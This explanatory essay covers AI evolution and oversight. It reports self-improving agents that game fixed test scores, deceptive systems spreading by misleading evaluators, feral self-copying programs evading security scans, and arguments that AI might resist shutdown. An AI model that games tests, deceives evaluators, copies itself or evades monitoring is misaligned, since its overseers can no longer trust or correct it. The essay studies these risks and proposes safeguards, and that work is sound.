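The model also shows that agents can get worse as their test scores improve if the test rewards the wrong target. Suppose the right balance is 80%, but the test gives its highest score to 50%. A lineage that starts at 90% loses about 0.04 per generation. As it moves to 50%, its test score rises to the maximum, but its real loss rises to 0.19. Trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the mistake, but may take a long time.

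Faster improvement leaves less time for oversight. If a system removes 10% of its remaining shortfall on the test in each generation, it needs 44 generations to remove 99% of it. A system that removes half each time needs only seven. If somebody inspects both every ten generations, the slower system will still have 35% of its shortfall left at the first inspection, and the faster one 0.1%. If the test turns out to be the wrong target, there may still be time to redirect the slower system, but the faster one will practically have finished adapting to it.

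Inspections therefore have to become more frequent as evolution speeds up, and more frequent still if each generation also takes less time. They also have to measure something besides the test score, because the score improves throughout. Lo and Zhao conclude that independent evaluation must keep pace with AI development, and that people must remain able to slow it down or intervene. Their model has only two actions and isn't a forecast for any real system, but it shows that faster search does not correct the target.

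### Is aligning open-ended AI a separate problem?

Hughes and colleagues say that directing an open-ended system is an unsolved problem. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* goes further and argues that such a system's changing values make alignment a distinct problem. The self-improving agents can help examine this claim because most of them still work towards a fixed score.

Many of the same failures occur with a fixed score. A variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score without doing what its designers wanted. The permission-checking programs became unsafe although each had a clear purpose, and the agent with six tasks got worse even as its score on an unchanging test improved. So returning from open-ended to directed search doesn't avoid these problems.

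In each case, people could correct the system by comparing it with something outside it, such as an updated rule, a longer test, a correct original program or a set of human decisions. But an open-ended search may produce things that nobody has prepared a comparison for. If it invents a new kind of organisation or a new way for agents to communicate, there is no record of human judgments on whether it is good.

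A designer could set a limit instead of a target, much as a rule can delete every string that doesn't begin with 1. The permission rules do this by allowing any method that doesn't involve unauthorised actions. This may be the most promising way to keep a system safe while letting it find surprising methods, but someone still has to anticipate the kinds of harm. For example, a rule about which files an agent may open doesn't stop it from deceiving a person into opening them.

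The position paper's argument is also about changing values, which these experiments hardly test. In all three self-improving systems, evolution changed the agents' instructions and tools but not the language model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues hope that later versions will retrain the model too. Such a system could change the model's trained tendencies, including any tendency to please its grader, and a fixed test of its work might not reveal the change.

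Every remedy in these experiments also depends on someone controlling which programs run. Refreshing the scores could lead to an unsafe program being replaced because the experimenters' system decided what to run next, but it would not affect copies that spread outside that system.

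## The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will gradually cause humans to lose control of how AI evolves. In his account, companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt whichever AI systems work best and let them make more and more decisions. He expects the systems that spread this way to be selfish, meaning that they promote their own survival at people's expense. Philosophers and biologists have argued about this since, most directly in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026.

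### Natural selection or domestication?

Lecture slides by Hendrycks (2024) give the argument in three steps:

1. Evolution by natural selection produces selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
3. Future AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish, which will weaken human control.

The first step comes from biology, where helping others evolves only under certain conditions, such as when animals are related or can return favours. Hendrycks thinks advanced AI systems are unlikely to meet those conditions. The second step relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, the same variation, selection and heredity seen in the bit strings. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, since there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones.

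Farm animals also meet Lewontin's conditions, and many are docile. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may count as natural selection in the broad sense set by those conditions. But they argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, and that Hendrycks moves from the broad sense to the blind one without justifying it.

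They borrow an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits. AI development differs from typical evolution in the wild on at least four of these dimensions.

| | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where features come from | One or two parents | Many earlier systems, including competitors' |
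| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Largely engineers' plans |
| What decides who reproduces | Success in surviving and breeding | Choices by developers, regulators and customers |

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the last row. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Current AI fully meets that test, since people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they only partly meet it. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army that bred AI for lethality would get lethal AI, just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs.

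Hendrycks also argues that competition may push developers to choose systems they would rather not have. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely too, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines for crashes. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed its poor security.

A plane crash is obvious, though, while a customer may never notice that an AI system has misled them. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its inner workings are obscure. Competition can favour safety when buyers can recognise failures, as with airlines, but Hendrycks's worry is more plausible where they can't.

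They also agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and very dangerous if the systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power.

### The case for a new kind of risk

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in PNAS that this could happen soon. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which an open environment selects.

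The breeder and ecosystem scenarios both already exist in software. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes the paper's examples. In the breeder scenario, researchers have evolved better instructions for language models, and a system called AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from simple mathematical operations, rediscovering basic machine learning ideas. Tierra, where parasites evolved, is a small, enclosed version of the ecosystem scenario.

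Müller and colleagues think the danger could begin well before AI matches human intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria made much of the Earth hostile to earlier life just by releasing oxygen.

They see two reasons why the breeder scenario might not last. First, farmers have mostly selected for traits that don't help an animal escape, such as milk yield, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape. Second, imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

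Suppose each copy of a feral program makes ten more, and a security scan deletes 95% of them. On average, each program leaves only half a copy, so the population shrinks. Now suppose a rare variant is better at evading the scan, which deletes only 80% of its copies. Each program of that variant leaves two copies on average, so the variant doubles every round while its relatives die out. Without the scan, the variant would have had no advantage.

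The paper concludes that only complete control is enough. But in this example, the scan would still work if it deleted more than 90% of every variant's copies, since each variant would then leave less than one surviving copy on average. The scan would have to be that effective against variants that don't exist yet, too.

### Why AI might evolve faster than animals

One reason is that AI systems can pass on what they learn, as in Lamarckian evolution. Lo and Zhao trace this idea to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who predicted that artificial organisms might take control of their own evolution and change far faster than living things.

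AI developers can also combine improvements from separate lineages by merging two models, or by adding a small set of trained weights, called an adapter, to an existing one. Lenski's bacteria couldn't exchange genes, so each population had only the mutations that arose within it. Bacteria in nature can pick up genes from other species, including genes for resistance. An AI system might even work out which abilities it lacks and look for code that provides them.

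Boudry and Friederich cite the same mixing of lineages as evidence that AI evolution is less Darwinian, since mixing leaves no separate family lines for selection to act on. Both points can be true, because mixing may make it harder for one selfish lineage to emerge but would also let a harmful trait spread quickly once it appeared.

Müller and colleagues go further and suggest that AI could bring about a major evolutionary transition, like the one from single cells to bodies. They point to new ways of passing on information and to teams of AI agents that work as units. But they acknowledge that AI still depends on people for maintenance, and that limits on how people deploy it prevent open-ended evolution.

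Whether teams of agents count as a transition depends on the definition. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions that create a new unit of selection from those that only change how information is stored and passed on. Under the stricter definition, which requires a new unit of selection, a team would qualify only if selection acted on the whole team. If a company replaces the weakest agent in a team and keeps the others, it is still selecting individual agents.

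The paper's proposed guardrails don't depend on this question. They include human approval for any deployment, checks on where adapters and merged models come from, and routine tests for deception so that deceptive systems don't spread. The paper also recommends licences, audits and gradual releases. Its main recommendation, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is to keep the copying of AI systems under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

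### Are many breeders still breeders?

Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary in July 2026, and Müller and colleagues answered in the same journal. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of Boudry's commentary, addresses their objections one by one.

They had objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over selection. Anyone can download an open model, alter it and share the result, so thousands of users and companies do the selecting. Some reward systems for holding people's attention or getting past filters. The critics think this looks more like ecology than farming.

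Boudry answers that selection by many separate breeders is still breeding. Medieval farmers had no central plan, and their different preferences produced countless crop varieties rather than a single selfish type. If a company breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from the company's aims, much as it does with cigarettes.

That is a fair objection to calling the result blind evolution. But it is less reassuring to someone who wants to steer AI towards a particular goal, because thousands of people with conflicting aims may be steering it too, which could leave no one person in control.

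### Can deception pay?

Boudry and Friederich had also considered an AI that pretends to be docile so that people will keep it. They objected that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Boudry adds that when language models appear deceptive, they are mostly continuing stories like those in their training data, and that developers retrain models that deceive people, so deception should make a model less likely to be kept.

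*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) suggests that deception could spread without any selfish motive. In its model, AI systems design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each one gets. If misleading the evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success, selection favours both real ability and deception.

For example, suppose people copy systems in proportion to their evaluation scores. An honest system scores 10. A deceptive one earns 9 points through ability and 3 by misleading its evaluators, so it scores 12. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by 20% each round. If 1% of systems are deceptive at first, about half will be after 25 rounds, even though people controlled all the copying and nobody wanted deception.

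Now suppose the evaluators catch and delete a share $c$ of the deceptive systems each round. Honest systems come out ahead if

$$12(1-c)<10,$$

which means catching more than one in six. Boudry may well be right if developers catch deception often enough, and Müller and colleagues may be right if they don't. Boudry cites improving scores on alignment tests, but a system that was good at misleading evaluators would also do well on such tests.

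Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for winning over a human judge, but objective tests can also reward the wrong thing, as they did with the program that returned an empty list. The model is also simple, in that its AI systems can't communicate or adapt their designs to how people behave.

### Ability, control and rare failures

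Boudry doesn't accept that selecting for intelligence weakens control. Chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster, and they are no harder to control than before. He argues that a wish to survive or dominate has to be programmed in or evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while developers want general AI to write software and persuade people, which would also help it avoid control. There is a separate argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to stay switched on. Boudry and Friederich set it aside because it doesn't depend on evolution, and Boudry finds it weak. If it is right, however, domesticated AI could resist control without first going feral.

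Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. A 95% chance would require about three million tests. If people then used the system for 100 million tasks, they could expect about 100 failures.

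Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that judging AI by its behaviour carries some risk, but points out that breeders have always worked this way. They bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties. A bad potato variety spreads slowly, while a company can release millions of copies of a faulty AI system in a day. However, AI developers can look inside their systems to some extent, which ancient dog breeders could not.

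### When selecting for one trait damages another

Müller and colleagues also say that usefulness trades off against control. They give no measurements in their reply, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally how selecting for one useful trait can damage another.

They set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems. The agents all used the same language model, but each had its own written instructions. In two simulated markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other charged agents one unit for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote, so they lost money if they used more than 100 tokens per answer.

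When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, which received an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. In a third group, the agents had no money, and the researchers replaced two of them at random each round. The table shows averages over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
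|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for tokens made the agents much less accurate, though the market paid the same for right and wrong answers. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread, and agents that wrote less made more mistakes because the model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working. The drop in accuracy was a correlated response to selection for shorter answers, like those in animal breeding.

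No agent could have planned this, because none knew the payment rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. The experiment therefore supports the claim that evolution can produce harmful behaviour without harmful intention. But it was a breeder scenario, since the researchers set the payments and did the copying. They also tested only one model and relied on a link between accuracy and length that they already knew about. A customer who checked the answers would soon have stopped paying for wrong ones.

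Pilgrim and colleagues measured accuracy but not obedience, so the experiment doesn't show that useful agents become harder to control. A follow-up could reward speed alone and record whether agents become less likely to ask permission before risky actions.

### Precaution and the chance of going feral

Müller and colleagues base much of their argument on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is not a reason to delay "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible harm. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

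Boudry replies that caution can also do harm. He thinks opposition to nuclear power caused tens of thousands of early deaths, because countries burned more fossil fuels instead. When some countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots, they left people exposed to COVID-19, which caused far more clots. But he grants that even Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophes that can't be undone.

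The Rio wording is more modest than either side's use of it suggests. It calls for cost-effective measures, so anyone applying it must consider what a measure would cost. Planning for the worst case regardless of cost goes beyond it.

The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves. According to the reply, this could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry agrees that self-replicating AI will probably get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a real catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

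These comparisons are only partly reassuring. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without varying, so they hardly evolve. We also see fewer of the hosts that parasites wiped out, because they are gone. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but expects well-behaved AI systems to help people fight feral ones. That depends on the well-behaved systems remaining controllable, which is part of the dispute.

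### What an evolvability assessment would record

Rana and Singh (2026) point out in their letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is hard to enforce unless regulators can measure it. They propose assessing five properties of the whole system around a model, not just the model itself.

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer customers. The agent can look up orders and give refunds of up to $50, and it saves notes after each conversation. Once a week, another model writes five new versions of its instructions. The shop tries them all, and an employee approves the one with the best customer ratings. An assessment might record the following.

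| Property | Finding for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Can it create copies of itself? | No. The shop's server starts up to 40 copies at busy times |
| What passes to later versions? | Instructions, saved notes and tools |
| What creates variation? | Weekly changes to the instructions and daily changes to the notes |
| What selects among versions? | Customer ratings, then an employee's approval |
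| What can it reach outside itself? | Order records and the refund system, but no web browser or cloud account |

This agent has heredity, variation and selection, so it is evolving in Lewontin's sense. It is still clearly in the breeder scenario because the shop controls copying and an employee makes the final choice. An assessment based only on whether a system is evolving would flag many harmless systems like this one.

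Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records. If the shop's ratings rose for two months because the agent had started giving refunds to anyone who complained, the records would show when this began and which version to restore. But restoring the old instructions wouldn't be enough if the agent had written "customers are happier after a refund" in its notes, so the records need to cover memory as well.

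Their proposed limits would bar AI from renting cloud computers without human involvement and from deploying itself unsupervised, and would require developers to specify shutdown tests in advance. Giving the shop's agent a cloud account and letting it rent servers would clearly cross the first limit. It is less clear whether the second applies if the shop's software automatically installs the version with the best ratings, since the agent isn't deploying itself but nobody is supervising the choice.

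Most of these are yes-or-no rules, not measurements. A useful number to add might be $R$, the average number of further copies that each copy starts without human approval. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. If $R$ is below 1 and stays the same, one unauthorised copy leads to an average total, including itself, of

$$\frac{1}{1-R}.$$

That is two copies if $R$ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If $R$ is above 1, the number can keep growing. The shop's agent has an $R$ of 0. A regulator would have to remeasure $R$ after each important change, since a new version might spread better than the one that passed.

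### What could change their minds

Both sides think that people control the copying of AI today and that blind evolution is dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree about whether human selection will keep working as AI becomes more capable, and about how much evidence should come before regulation.

The second disagreement could remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Two people might both put the chance of AI going feral and causing a catastrophe at 1%, yet one might want strict controls immediately while the other waited for clearer signs. They can still agree to ban self-replicating agents, because few people would lose much from a ban. People would lose much more under central control over all copying, since it is hard to see how they could still freely download and modify open models.

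Boudry has said that deception would be truly Darwinian if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations because they deceive. He should therefore reconsider his view if deceptive models kept spreading after developers tried to remove them. Müller and colleagues should worry less if several generations of more capable models became easier to control, including on tests their developers had never trained them for. Hendrycks should worry less if customers and regulators reliably drove unsafe AI off the market.

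Researchers could look for such evidence now by comparing open models with the altered versions that people make from them, and checking whether the versions copied most are also better at deceiving evaluators or getting past safety filters. They would have to compare versions of similar ability, since people may copy a model just because it is more capable. If the same pattern appeared in many separate lineages, it would be hard to attribute to a few people choosing badly which models to copy.
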